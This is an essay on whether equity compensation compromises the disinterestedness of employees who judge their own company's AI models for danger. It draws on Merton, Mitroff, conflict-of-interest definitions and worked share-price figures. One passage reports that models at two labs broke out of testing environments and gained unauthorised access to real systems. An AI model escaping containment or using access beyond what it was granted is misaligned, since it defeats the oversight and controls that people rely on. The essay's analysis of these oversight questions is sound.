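# Equity compensation and the disinterestedness of researchers who assess their employer's AI models

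## Disinterestedness, conflicts of interest and the people who assess AI models

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, employ people to judge how dangerous those systems are. Most of these people receive part of their pay as company shares or rights to shares, whose value depends partly on the models reaching the market. Science and medicine have older versions of the same problem. Sociologists of science discuss it in terms of *disinterestedness*, a norm that the American sociologist Robert Merton described in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), while physicians and lawyers use the term *conflict of interest*.

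Suppose that a biologist at one of these companies has to test whether its next model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Two weeks before the release, the model does well at some steps and fails at several others, though it might do better at those with more skilful prompting. If she writes that the model is below the level of danger at which the company has promised extra protections, the release goes ahead. If she writes that she cannot rule out that it has passed that level, the release probably slips, and engineers have to build safeguards that paying customers may dislike. She also holds shares in her employer, so one answer is better for her savings than the other, even if she is entirely honest and nobody has put any pressure on her.

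The biologist is an *assessor*, a person whose work or sign-off helps decide how dangerous a company judges its AI model to be. *Sign-off* means an approval that a release or report needs before it can go ahead. Besides testers, assessors include the engineers who write the test questions and the software that runs them, and the staff who try to draw out abilities that a model does not show at first. They also include whoever drafts the summary for executives and the executives who approve the release. Government institutes and specialist firms test some models from outside, but the company's own employees do most of the work and see more of it than anyone else.

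Companies set rules for these assessments and report the findings in three kinds of document. A *safety framework* is a company's published rules for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding what to do about them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. These rules typically link a level of dangerous ability to a set of precautions, so whether the biologist writes "below the level" or "cannot rule it out" can affect which precautions the company has to take. A *system card* is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and risk judgments, and the biologist's finding might fill a paragraph and a chart there. A *risk report* is a periodic document in which the company makes its case about how much risk its models pose and whether it has good reason to continue.

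*Equity* means ownership in the employer, which staff hold as shares, options or restricted stock units. An *option* is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price. If that price is $10, the holder can make $40 when the share reaches $50, but has no reason to exercise the option when the share is at $8. A *restricted stock unit* (RSU) is a promise of a share once the holder has met certain conditions, usually continued employment, and it keeps some value as long as the share does. Both kinds of award normally *vest*, or become the employee's to keep, in stages, so an assessor who has worked somewhere for two years may own some equity outright and stand to lose the rest on leaving. The amounts vary a great deal with the company and the date of joining.

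### Merton's norm

By 1942, the Nazi government had driven many of Germany's scientists out of their posts, and Merton was concerned less with money than with what social arrangements allow science to do its work. He thought the goal of science was to extend certified knowledge, and he named four norms that serve it. Under *universalism*, scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Under what he called "communism" (many later writers prefer "communality"), findings belong to the whole community and scientists have a duty to publish them. *Organised scepticism* means suspending judgment and then examining every belief by evidence and logic, without deference. The fourth norm is *disinterestedness*.

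Merton argued that what sets scientists apart is "a distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives". Observers had credited them with a passion for knowledge, idle curiosity and concern for humanity, but he thought the whole search for a special scientific motive was misdirected. His use of "disinterestedness" therefore differs from ordinary speech, in which a disinterested person has nothing to gain. He also denied that disinterestedness is the same as altruism, or interested action the same as egoism, because equating them confuses institutions with motives.

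Scientific institutions tell their members to report what they find, whoever benefits, and back the instruction with sanctions. A scientist who wants fame or a better job then generally does best by reporting honestly, because exposure would deny him what he wants. A scientist who has internalized the norm also feels some inner conflict when he breaks it, even if nobody else notices. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, likewise treats disinterestedness as a feature of institutions, not a trait of individual scientists.

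On this reading, the biologist's shares do not by themselves violate the norm. A physicist who hopes for a Nobel Prize also has a large personal stake in how an experiment comes out. Merton would ask what keeps that stake from influencing the published result.

Merton's evidence was the rarity of fraud, which he called virtually absent from the annals of science. He thought this was probably because scientists police each other's work, perhaps more rigorously than people in any other field. He saw no satisfactory evidence for some people's explanation that science recruits people of unusual integrity.

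### Whether the checks hold inside a company

Merton's argument relied mainly on the public and testable character of science. Researchers publish what they did and others can repeat it, so a false claim is unlikely to succeed. He admitted that competition for priority tempts people to beat their rivals by illicit means, but thought such impulses "can find scant opportunity for expression".

An assessment inside an AI company starts out private. The biologist's test questions, the transcripts of the model's answers and the version of the model she tested all stay with her employer. There is a good reason for some of this secrecy, since a detailed account of where a model helped with a pathogen would be useful to someone who wanted to cause harm. The system card makes part of the work public, but it usually appears after the company has decided to release the model, and it gives conclusions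 and selected results, seldom the material readers would need to reanalyse them. Once the model is on sale, outside researchers can test the public version. They cannot easily repeat her tests on a version without safeguards, and they cannot test a model that the company keeps for its own use at all.

Merton disapproved of withholding findings, even innocently, as the English chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish did when he left important discoveries unpublished. Scientists esteemed Cavendish for his talent and perhaps his modesty, but Merton thought the modesty seriously misplaced, because a discoverer owes his findings to everyone else. He also noted that commercial law allows such secrecy, citing an American court's ruling in a case involving the Bell Telephone Company that an inventor may keep his knowledge from the public. An AI company that withholds its test data is in the inventor's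 position. It breaks no general rule of property, but it loses the protection against error that Merton thought publication gives.

Scientists also answer to their peers, or "compeers" in Merton's word, who know enough to recognise a bad argument. This check partly survives inside frontier companies, which employ many capable researchers. Nothing prevents a colleague from reading the biologist's draft and telling her that the mixed results deserve a graver conclusion. But a rival at another university gains from exposing a mistake, since the exposure is itself a publication, while a colleague who holds shares in the company loses something, at least in the short run, if the correction would delay the release. Over a longer period the incentive may reverse, because a disaster that investigators traced to the model would hurt the share price too. Some colleagues will also have joined because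 they worry about AI, and may care more about the finding than the money. These considerations help, but they fall short of the situation Merton had in mind, in which the critic's own ambition routinely favours the truth.

Sanctions are weaker still. In academic science, the penalty falls on the person whose result fails when others repeat it. The biologist can err in either direction, with very different consequences for her. If she refuses to rule out a danger that does not exist, everyone can see the delay, and her managers can estimate what it costs the company. If she passes a model that is in fact dangerous, the mistake may never come to light, since severe misuse is rare and investigators may struggle to trace it to one model. The people best placed to penalise her are also the people who wanted the release. The remaining check is the norm she has internalised, which may be strong.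 But it works through a conflict that she feels, so it does not correct a judgment she has shaded without noticing.

Merton thought scientists were less tempted to abuse their expertise than physicians and lawyers, who can exploit the credulity, ignorance and dependence of their lay clients. But he warned that when scientists come to deal mainly with laymen, "there develop incentives for evading the mores of science", and that people abuse expert authority when control by qualified peers breaks down. He was thinking of racial doctrine in totalitarian states. An uninstructed reader, he observed, sees little difference between a spokesman's pronouncement on race and a newspaper report on wave mechanics, and cannot check either.

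Most readers of a system card are laymen in this sense, including customers, journalists and most legislators. A biosecurity specialist knows what questions to ask, but she can't answer them if she has the company's conclusions and none of its data. Merton's warning therefore applies to company assessments even if their writers act in good faith, because it concerns the position of the people who write them and the people who must rely on them.

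### Critics of the norm

Sociologists who later studied scientists at work found few detached ones. *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* describes how Ian Mitroff of the University of Pittsburgh interviewed more than 40 scientists on the Apollo moon programme four times over three years, between lunar missions. He wanted to see whether those who had committed themselves to a theory of the moon's nature or origin before Apollo 11 would give it up as the data came back. The scientists kept naming the same few colleagues as the most likely to cling to their pet hypotheses. Virtually all of them laughed at the notion of a dispassionate observer of nature, and one said, "The disinterested scientist is a myth". Another thought that no reputable scientist consciously falsifies evidence, but that scientists do subconsciously give less priority to data that goes against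 them.

Mitroff argued in *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) that science has counter-norms that oppose Merton's norms. He traced universalism to the impersonal character of science and an opposing counter-norm to its personal character. He saw the two sets as restraining each other, and doubted that science could have arisen on Merton's norms alone.

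The moon scientists Mitroff studied also defended their partisanship. One said he would not want colleagues without bias, because many sides of an argument would then never find a spokesman. Mitroff took this defence seriously, though he allowed that much of it might be rationalisation. The argument is a good one when advocates on the other side have access to the same evidence, as the rival theorists of the moon did. An assessor who leans towards release, in a company where most people lean towards release, has no such opponent unless the company appoints one or lets one in. Mitroff also studied people attached to theories, not money, though some of what he found may apply to both.

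In *Normative dissonance in science* (2007), Anderson, Martinson and De Vries surveyed a much larger group about Merton's norms. The 3,247 respondents, roughly half of those approached, were early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Christensen, Freese and Miguel describe the method in detail in *What Is Ethical Research?* (2019). Respondents rated statements of six norms (Merton's four and two later additions) and six matching counter-norms on a scale from 0 to 2. They rated each statement three times, for how far it should represent scientists' behaviour, how far it represented their own behaviour, and how far it represented the typical behaviour of others. The researchers then totalled the ratings for the norms and for the counter-norms, and counted a scientist as favouring neither when the two totals were within a point of each other.

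Roughly 90 per cent of the scientists surveyed endorsed the norms over the counter-norms, and between 60 and 70 per cent said that they generally lived by the norms. Only 5 to 10 per cent thought that other scientists did, and 60 to 75 per cent thought that other scientists followed the counter-norms more. Christensen and colleagues lean towards believing the answers about other scientists, because people are franker about others than about themselves. Economists who study corruption ask firm owners about the bribes that similar firms pay for the same reason. Christensen and colleagues concede that respondents may instead have heard of a few notorious frauds and unfairly judged the whole field by them.

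Two of the survey's comparisons bear on frontier AI development, which is both commercial and highly competitive. Academic researchers reported more adherence to the norms than researchers at for-profit firms, and scientists who described their field as competitive showed less adherence than others. The published percentages pool all six norms, however, so they don't isolate disinterestedness. Christensen and colleagues also explain the gap between universities and firms mainly by the firms' need to keep data proprietary, which makes the finding at least as much about secrecy as about personal gain.

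The questionnaire also defined disinterestedness differently from Merton. It described researchers as "motivated by the desire for knowledge and discovery", and not by possible personal gain. The matching counter-norm was that they compete for funding and recognition. But Merton had said explicitly that the norm is not about motives, and he considered competition for recognition a normal part of science. A scientist's truthful report that everyone around her is ambitious would therefore not contradict his account. The survey does show that scientists distrust one another's motives, which strengthens the case for checks.

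Later surveys have had similar trouble with disinterestedness. *Adherence to norms and counter-norms* (Gilmore, 2024) describes a 2008 study in which Macfarlane and Cheng asked academics about three norms and found disinterestedness the least popular. They defined it as personal detachment from truth claims and had about 60 answers to the relevant items. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* reports that a small majority of the researchers surveyed thought that researchers should change their interests to get funding. A larger majority thought that personal beliefs and values should at least sometimes influence intellectual work. *Why researchers cut corners* started with five survey questions for each of Merton's norms and applied a factor analysis, which groups questions that people answer alike. Ten questions survived,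 in three groups that matched the other three norms, and disinterestedness dropped out. Apparently researchers do not hold a single attitude that could be called disinterestedness. That is a problem for anyone who wants to promote it as an attitude, but much less of one for Merton, who was describing an institutional arrangement.

Christensen and colleagues call Merton's claim that scientists almost never commit fraud the part of his essay most out of touch with contemporary science. They cite Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data for years and compared his situation to having a jar of cookies on his desk with nobody watching. Merton was wrong about how much policing scientists do, but Stapel's account fits fairly well with his explanation that policing prevents fraud, since Stapel's fraud continued where checking had lapsed.

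John Ziman, a British physicist who turned to the study of science, made the criticism that comes closest to the AI case. In *Real Science* (2000), he accepted Merton's norms as an idealised but not unrealistic picture of academic research, and argued that industrial research violates them at almost every point. The essay *Post-Academic Science* (2009) reproduces long passages from the book. Ziman described industrial science with the acronym PLACE, which stands for proprietary, local, authoritarian, commissioned and expert. Firms own the knowledge and need not publish it. Research addresses local technical problems, managers have authority over researchers, the work is commissioned to meet practical goals, and firms value scientists as problem solvers.

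The biologist's test fits the description closely. Her results belong to the company and concern one model and one release. Her managers decide what follows from them, and the safety framework and the launch schedule determine what she tests and by when. The fit is imperfect in one respect, because AI companies publish system cards and a purely proprietary firm would not. Ziman thought that scientists who work for interested bodies can usually be trusted to tell "nothing but the truth" on matters they know about, but are not bound to tell "the whole truth". Their employers often prevent them from voicing doubts that would put their testimony in a different light. A system card could therefore report every included test accurately and still omit the one that worried the biologist most.

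Andrew Aberdein, reviewing Ziman's *Real Science* in 2003, pointed out that it contains no case studies and rests on Ziman's own considerable experience as a scientist and administrator. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt used a case study in *Design Rules* (2006) to test the complaint that research for immediate use yields less valuable knowledge than research out of curiosity. He examined industrial work in the 1990s on giant magnetoresistance, an effect in which a magnetic field sharply changes the electrical resistance of thin layers of metal. Manufacturers used the effect to read data from hard disks. Wilholt came to a more favourable view of industrial research than the complaint allows.

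Commercial pressure can keep research accurate where the product itself exposes errors. A firm that fools itself about a disk drive soon finds out, because the drive does not work. But if a firm fools itself about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, the model sells just as well, perhaps for years. Assessments of rare and severe harm mostly lack the feedback that a failed product provides.

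*Merton Redux*, a 2026 essay by the sociologists Aviles and Vertesi in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, concedes that Merton's norms failed as a description of what scientists do but defends them as a prescription, which he drew from watching a dictatorship take over German science. On their account, he was asking which structures can protect inquiry from outside power. They see his answer in American public agencies, in peer review of grants, restrictions on conflicts of interest, and layers of oversight by people at arm's length from political direction. This reading does not vindicate everything in Merton's own essay, since he plainly thought he was reporting facts about fraud. But it gives the norm a use that the surveys and interviews do not undermine, which is to check whether an institution has these structures, whatever its members feel. Aviles and Vertesi are concerned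 with protection from the state, so applying their reading to a private employer extends their argument.

### Conflict of interest

Merton set science apart from medicine because physicians serve laymen. Medicine therefore needed a way to talk about professionals whose clients cannot check their work, and it borrowed one from the law of fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must act in someone else's interest. Medical journals began to treat conflicts of interest seriously in the 1980s. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. Most later writers start from this definition, and *Financial Conflicts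 of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick 2003) quotes it in full.

The primary interest comes from the professional's duty, which for an assessor is to give an accurate account of how dangerous the model is. Thompson stressed that the secondary interest is usually legitimate in itself, and may even be a necessary and desirable part of professional life. Equity fits that description, since it helps companies hire and keep people, including assessors, and wanting it is not improper. Thompson did not think money was more harmful than other secondary interests. Rules focus on it because it is more objective than an interest such as vanity, and an employer can count an assessor's shares.

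The US Institute of Medicine adopted a close variant of this definition in its 2009 report. Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* page reproduces the wording, which defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that "creates a risk" of undue influence on professional judgment or actions. The secondary interests listed there include not only money but also the desire for professional advancement, recognition for personal achievement, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues. An assessor who owns no shares may still want a promotion, or may like the people who spent a year building the model.

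The change from "tends" to "creates a risk" is small but useful, because Thompson's "tends" invites argument about how often judgment is actually swayed. Under the Institute's wording, the conflict exists as soon as the circumstances do, which suits AI assessors because most of the evidence on how often judgment is swayed comes from other professions. *Conflicts of Interest (COI)*, teaching material from the Office of Research Integrity, the US agency that deals with research misconduct, states most plainly that the conflict "lies in the situation", not in anything the individual does or fails to do.

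A conflict of interest can therefore exist without bias, as when an assessor with a fortune in shares reaches the right answer. An assessor with no stake at all can also underrate a danger through carelessness, which is an error without a conflict. On the Institute's definition, the conflict is the risk itself, so it exists before anybody proves that it changed a decision, although people sometimes call it "potential" until then. A conflict is also easier to identify than bias. Nobody can easily show that money influenced a particular judgment, least of all the person who made it, but anyone with access to the pay records can see the stake before the judgment takes place. Separating the two also makes it possible to say that the biologist has a conflict of interest without accusing her of anything.

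Both definitions are limited because they consider one professional at a time. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner used the history of medicine and a formal model to show that industry funding can bias a whole research community without corrupting any individual. This can happen when researchers use different methods and the community rewards merit. A sponsor funds researchers whose honest methods happen to favour its product. The money lets them produce more work, that work advances their careers, and their methods spread. Something similar could happen in a company that promotes the assessors whose tests most often give reassuring results. Each assessor might be sincere, and selling their shares would not reduce the bias.

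Thompson's definition thus concerns the assessor's stake, and Merton's norm concerns whatever keeps that stake from affecting the result. Together they raise three questions about any assessment of a model: whether the assessor gains from one answer, whether someone without that gain checks the work, and whether that person can see enough to check it. Assessors often do gain from one answer, but this need not invalidate the assessment if the answers to the other two questions are yes. The third question is the easiest to overlook. A reviewer who owns no shares but reads only the biologist's summary is independent of the company and yet, like Merton's layman, cannot tell a sound claim from a spurious one.

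## How much an assessor's equity can gain or lose from a finding

Until late 2026, outsiders had few firm figures for the equity that staff at a frontier AI company held. Anthropic then made its initial public offering (IPO) of shares and had to state the totals in its prospectus for investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the price was $83 a share and that trading had begun on the Nasdaq the day before.

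### What employees hold

The prospectus lists options over 1,774,342,693 shares and RSUs over another 1,026,660,010, which come to about $232.5 billion at $83 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) divided that by the roughly 5,300 people who worked at the company at the end of September, for an average of $43.9 million each. The average exercise price is only $2.91, so exercising all the options would cost $5.2 billion and lower the average to about $42.9 million. Tax would take a good deal more.

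The average is a poor guide to what any one employee holds. The prospectus gives only totals, so a few hundred early employees could own most of the pool while a recent recruit owns very little. The count leaves out shares that staff own outright, and it may include options belonging to people who have left. Some employees have pledged part of their equity to charity, so their personal stake is smaller than their holding.

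Anthropic's early employees matter most here because they joined when the company was worth a tiny fraction of its present value. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of them came from the AI safety community, so some of the people most worried about the technology probably hold the most valuable awards.

Anthropic's totals do not separate assessors from salespeople, so they do not show whether both groups receive equity on the same terms. People who do safety work can receive equity. Joe Carlsmith, for example, a philosopher who left a grant-making organisation for a job at Anthropic, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* that he would take it. He planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or if the shares lost value, but recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter objected that a person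 whose job includes evaluating the model's character should not stand to lose huge sums if they find that further training is unsafe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars outside organisations that review a risk report from having any financial interest in the company. The same rule applies to the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their reporting chain. The policy sets no such condition for the employees who draft the report, or for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer who approve it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the listing, states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, is intended to consist of "financially disinterested trustees".

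The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary offer a partial comparison. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian story, splits most of that into £87 million of salaries and £168 million of shares. Equity was therefore about two thirds of the pay, or roughly £1.5 million a person for one year. The previous year's average for salary and equity together was £1.1 million. The 2025 average probably understates what a researcher received, because the subsidiary also employs sales, marketing and government-affairs staff, and the highest packages went to AI researchers.

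Comparing the British and American figures directly would exaggerate the gap between the two companies. The £1.5 million is one year's awards, while the $43.9 million is everything outstanding after several years of awards and a steep rise in the share price.

Google DeepMind and Meta pay their researchers partly in shares of large listed companies that earn most of their money from advertising. A delayed model would probably move Alphabet's share price less than it would move Anthropic's, so a dollar of equity gives an assessor at Google DeepMind a smaller financial stake in any one release than it gives an assessor at Anthropic. Very large awards could offset this difference. In 2025, according to IT之家's summary, Meta was reportedly offering some recruits packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years.

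### What one finding could cost

Suppose the biologist with the pathogen test holds 100,000 RSUs. At $83 each, they are worth $8.3 million, about a fifth of the Anthropic average. If a delayed release cuts the share price by 5 per cent, her holding loses $415,000.

Her finding alone will not decide whether the release is delayed, however. The executives might delay it for other reasons, or go ahead with extra safeguards whatever she writes. The expected cost to her of the graver finding therefore depends on how much it raises the chance of a delay. If it raises that chance by ten percentage points, the expected cost is a tenth of $415,000, or $41,500.

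The market's reaction to other bad news is one rough guide to whether 5 per cent is a reasonable figure. In October 2026 Anthropic's third-quarter revenue disappointed, although it had grown 45 per cent in three months, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the fall implied by prediction markets at about 4 per cent. He thought it would have been larger if people had not already known that the company was going through a rough patch. Delays can also have a smaller effect than this. EconoTimes reports that safeguards against model theft held up Anthropic's frontier training by more than a month, and the company still listed at a value of about $1.1 trillion. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue.

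The share price also moves a lot for reasons unrelated to any assessor. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the opening price on the first day as $111.50 and the closing price on 20 November as $88.30. Over those two days the biologist's RSUs would have lost $2.3 million, more than five times the cost of the imagined delay. An assessor used to swings of this size may pay little attention to an expected cost of $41,500, but unlike the swings, that cost depends on what she writes.

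Options can lose a larger percentage of their value than RSUs do. An option to buy at $60 is worth $23 if exercised when the share price is $83. If the share price then falls 5 per cent, or $4.15, the option loses the same $4.15, which is 18 per cent of its value. The percentage loss on the option is the percentage fall in the share price multiplied by S/(S − K), where S is the share price before the fall and K is the exercise price. Here the multiplier is 83/23, or about 3.6.

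| Holding | Value at $83 | Loss from a 5% fall | Loss as a share of the holding | Expected cost at one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 RSUs | $8.3 million | $415,000 | 5% | $41,500 |
| 100,000 options at $2.91 | $8.0 million | $415,000 | 5.2% | $41,500 |
| 100,000 options at $60 | $2.3 million | $415,000 | 18% | $41,500 |
| About 361,000 options at $60 | $8.3 million | $1.5 million | 18% | $150,000 |

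The dollar loss on each option is the same as on each share. When two employees hold awards of equal value, the one whose options have a high exercise price loses more, because that employee needs about 3.6 times as many of them to reach $8.3 million. The average option at Anthropic costs so little to exercise that it behaves almost exactly like a share. Employees who received options after the company became valuable are more likely to have a high exercise price. The 18 per cent loss is an upper estimate for an option with years left to run. Such an option is worth more than its immediate exercise value, since the holder can wait for the price to recover, and its value falls by a smaller proportion.

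Many assessors will have much less at stake than the biologist. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months as a researcher, with about $700,000 in shares. The same 5 per cent fall would reduce a holding of that size by $35,000, and a one-in-ten chance of the fall amounts to an expected loss of $3,500. Someone with the average Anthropic holding would lose about $2.2 million from the fall, or $220,000 in expectation.

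These sums assume that the price is still low when the assessor sells. If a release slips by six weeks and the share price recovers by the spring, a holder who could not have sold before then loses nothing. Her loss therefore depends partly on when she is free to sell. Anthropic's employees are subject to a *lock-up*, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing, which the company lifts in stages. According to MarketWatch, officers, consultants, current and former employees, and directors who are not founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. More shares, including those of other holders, can be sold from 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and then after the annual results and each later earnings report. An assessor who intends to sell on 5 January would lose more from a finding that delays a December release than from the same finding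 in March.

### Whether shares make their holders careful

Defenders of equity pay can reply that shares also give assessors a reason to be careful, because a model that helped to cause a catastrophe might ruin the company and make the assessor's shares worthless. On this view, staff paid only a salary have less reason to be careful, since they could find another job.

The argument is right that a disaster would hurt shareholders, but the expected loss from a disaster has to be compared with the loss from a delay. Suppose a delay would cost the biologist 5 per cent of the value of her 100,000 RSUs and remove the danger completely, while an immediate release carries some chance of wiping the company out. If she considers only the expected value of her holding, she does better from immediate release whenever the chance of a wipe-out is below 5 per cent. For a holder of options at $60, the break-even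 chance is 18 per cent, because the delay would cost her $4.15 of the $23 she has to lose on each option.

People dislike losing nearly everything, and employees often have most of their wealth in one company, which counts in favour of equity. Suppose that the biologist has $1 million in other savings and what economists call logarithmic utility, meaning that falling from $8 million to $4 million is as bad for her as falling from $4 million to $2 million. Her break-even chance then drops from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent. She is more cautious than a diversified investor with the same shares, but a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe is still a lot to accept for the sake of one release date.

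The larger gap is between shareholders and everyone else. Under *limited liability*, shareholders can lose what they have invested in a company, but the people it harms cannot claim the shareholders' houses or savings. Suppose a company worth $1.1 trillion is about to release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm to outsiders, whose claims would take everything the company has. Delaying the release would remove the danger but cost the company 5 per cent of its value.

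Shareholders would lose a certain $55 billion from the delay and an expected $11 billion (1 per cent of $1.1 trillion) from the release, so they prefer the release. Society as a whole would lose the same $55 billion from the delay but an expected $100 billion from the release, so it prefers the delay. The preferences differ because $8.9 trillion of the harm is more than the company could pay and so does not affect the share price. In this example, the public would want the delay once the chance of disaster passed 0.55 per cent, about a ninth of the shareholders' threshold of 5 per cent.

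The lawyer and economist Steven Shavell described the general difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). An injurer who cannot pay for all the harm he might do has too little reason to take care. The example assumes that the victims win in court. If they could not prove that the model contributed to the harm, the company might lose far less than its whole value, and its shareholders would have even less reason to wait.

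An assessor's equity in Anthropic gives her the same incentive as it would in an ordinary corporation, although Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its registration statement, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. That duty may influence the people who run the company, but it does not change what a share pays.

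Reputation can make a company's share price reflect some of the harm its failures do to outsiders. This works best when failures are small, frequent and public, because customers learn about them quickly and can move to a competitor. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Incidents like these could well make a shareholder want stricter testing, although investors were still willing to value Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion a few months later. Reputation gives much less protection against a rare disaster, because customers have nothing to react to until it has happened.

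Long holding periods help for a related reason. If the biologist could not sell for ten years, the price she eventually got would reflect any harm discovered by then, including harm from a model she had passed. A lock-up that ends within about a year covers only the incidents that show up soon after a release. Anthropic's schedule was presumably meant to keep too many shares from reaching the market at once, and there is little reason to expect it to work as a safety measure. Even a ten-year restriction would leave the $8.9 trillion out of her calculation, because it would change when she sells but not how much she can lose.

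The argument that equity makes assessors more careful because they would share the company's losses in a disaster is weakest for the worst outcomes. An assessor who believes that a model might kill everyone already has every reason to stop it, whether or not she owns shares. Equity could plausibly improve her judgment about less extreme harms, if they are large enough to damage the company and visible enough for someone to trace them to it.

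### The price of dissent and departure

An assessor who objects to a release may feel she has to resign or fear losing her job. Either would cost her much more if some of her equity has not vested. Suppose the biologist's 100,000 RSUs vest evenly over four years and she leaves after two. She forfeits 50,000 of them, worth $4.15 million, a hundred times the expected cost of her finding. If arguing against the release raised her chance of losing her job by one percentage point, her expected loss would grow by $41,500. For an employee with a large unvested award, the risk to her job can easily matter more than any effect on the share price.

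An assessor who leaves could find a good salary elsewhere, but a new employer is unlikely to replace the growth in awards that she received when the company was worth less. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (February 2026) reported that the company was working on a deal to let some employees sell shares at that valuation or higher. By the listing in November, the company's value had roughly tripled, and the unvested part of an older award had grown accordingly. None of the RSUs in the prospectus total had met their service condition on 19 November. At the offering price they were worth about $85 billion, an average of $16 million per employee, and their holders would get that money only by staying.

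Wealth can have the opposite effect once an employee can spend it. Someone who has already sold $5 million of shares can afford to resign on principle, and Carlsmith plans to keep his commitments modest to preserve that freedom. The offer that Bloomberg described would have given some staff this kind of independence. The problem is greatest for employees who hold valuable shares they cannot sell. Ho could not legally sell his shares until after OpenAI's listing and lock-up, but he still said publicly that frontier companies were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell if they had the chance. His case shows that a stake does not always keep people quiet, though he was criticising the price of the shares, not the safety of a model, and he had already left.

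Employees across the technology industry normally lose unvested awards when they leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI employees could also lose equity that had already vested if they refused to sign a departure agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company and from mentioning that the agreement existed. OpenAI's shares had no public market, so staff could cash them in only through sales that the company arranged, and its documents suggested that it could exclude people from those sales as well.

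Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from their promise not to criticise it unless the promise was mutual. The threat could have worked even if OpenAI never carried it out, because departing employees could not know that it would not.

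Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the exit agreement, although he expected this to cost him equity that he said made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AI with general human-level ability. OpenAI later reversed its policy and he did not lose the equity, but he had refused before he knew of the reversal. His case shows that the potential loss did not deter everyone, but not how many others it did deter, because those who signed had promised not to discuss the agreement. The small number of complaints from former employees before May 2024 was therefore weak evidence of what they believed.

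In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also included non-disparagement clauses, and told the people who had signed them that they were free to say so. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 commits the company not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Any non-disparagement clause in an agreement must not stop the signer from raising those concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. Anthropic also promises to protect staff who report breaches of the policy from retaliation, and lets them report anonymously.

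These commitments remove the penalty that Kokotajlo faced. An Anthropic assessor who resigns over a release may say why, but she still gives up any unvested equity. The commitments are voluntary, and the board can change them if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose it, but it must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust and publish the change.

Jacob Coxon lost his Anthropic equity when he resigned in September 2026, as employees who leave before their shares vest ordinarily do. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and announced his resignation in posts on X warning that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic's equity starts to vest after six months and that he had left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. A commentary in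 Fortune (2026) argued that giving up the shares protected him from the charge that he was out to make millions.

That defence is good but incomplete, because Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, and nobody has published the value of that stake. A person who owns shares in one company and denounces its main rival has a conflict of interest. But Coxon's message seems to go mostly against his financial interest, since he accused both companies and the slowdown he wants would presumably reduce the value of OpenAI's shares along with Anthropic's.

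Coxon's case is only indirect evidence about assessors. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), and he did not resign over a particular safety finding. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he worried about the effect of pressure later. Leaving also cost him less than it would have cost most of his colleagues because he had not been there long. Someone two years into a grant would have had more to give up, but might also have had vested shares to fall back on.

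On 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke with the political scientist Rob Reich at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, quotes him as saying that AI companies, "as financial entities", want to go as fast as possible. He claimed that they talk about slowing down only to appease their employees and prevent a mass exodus.

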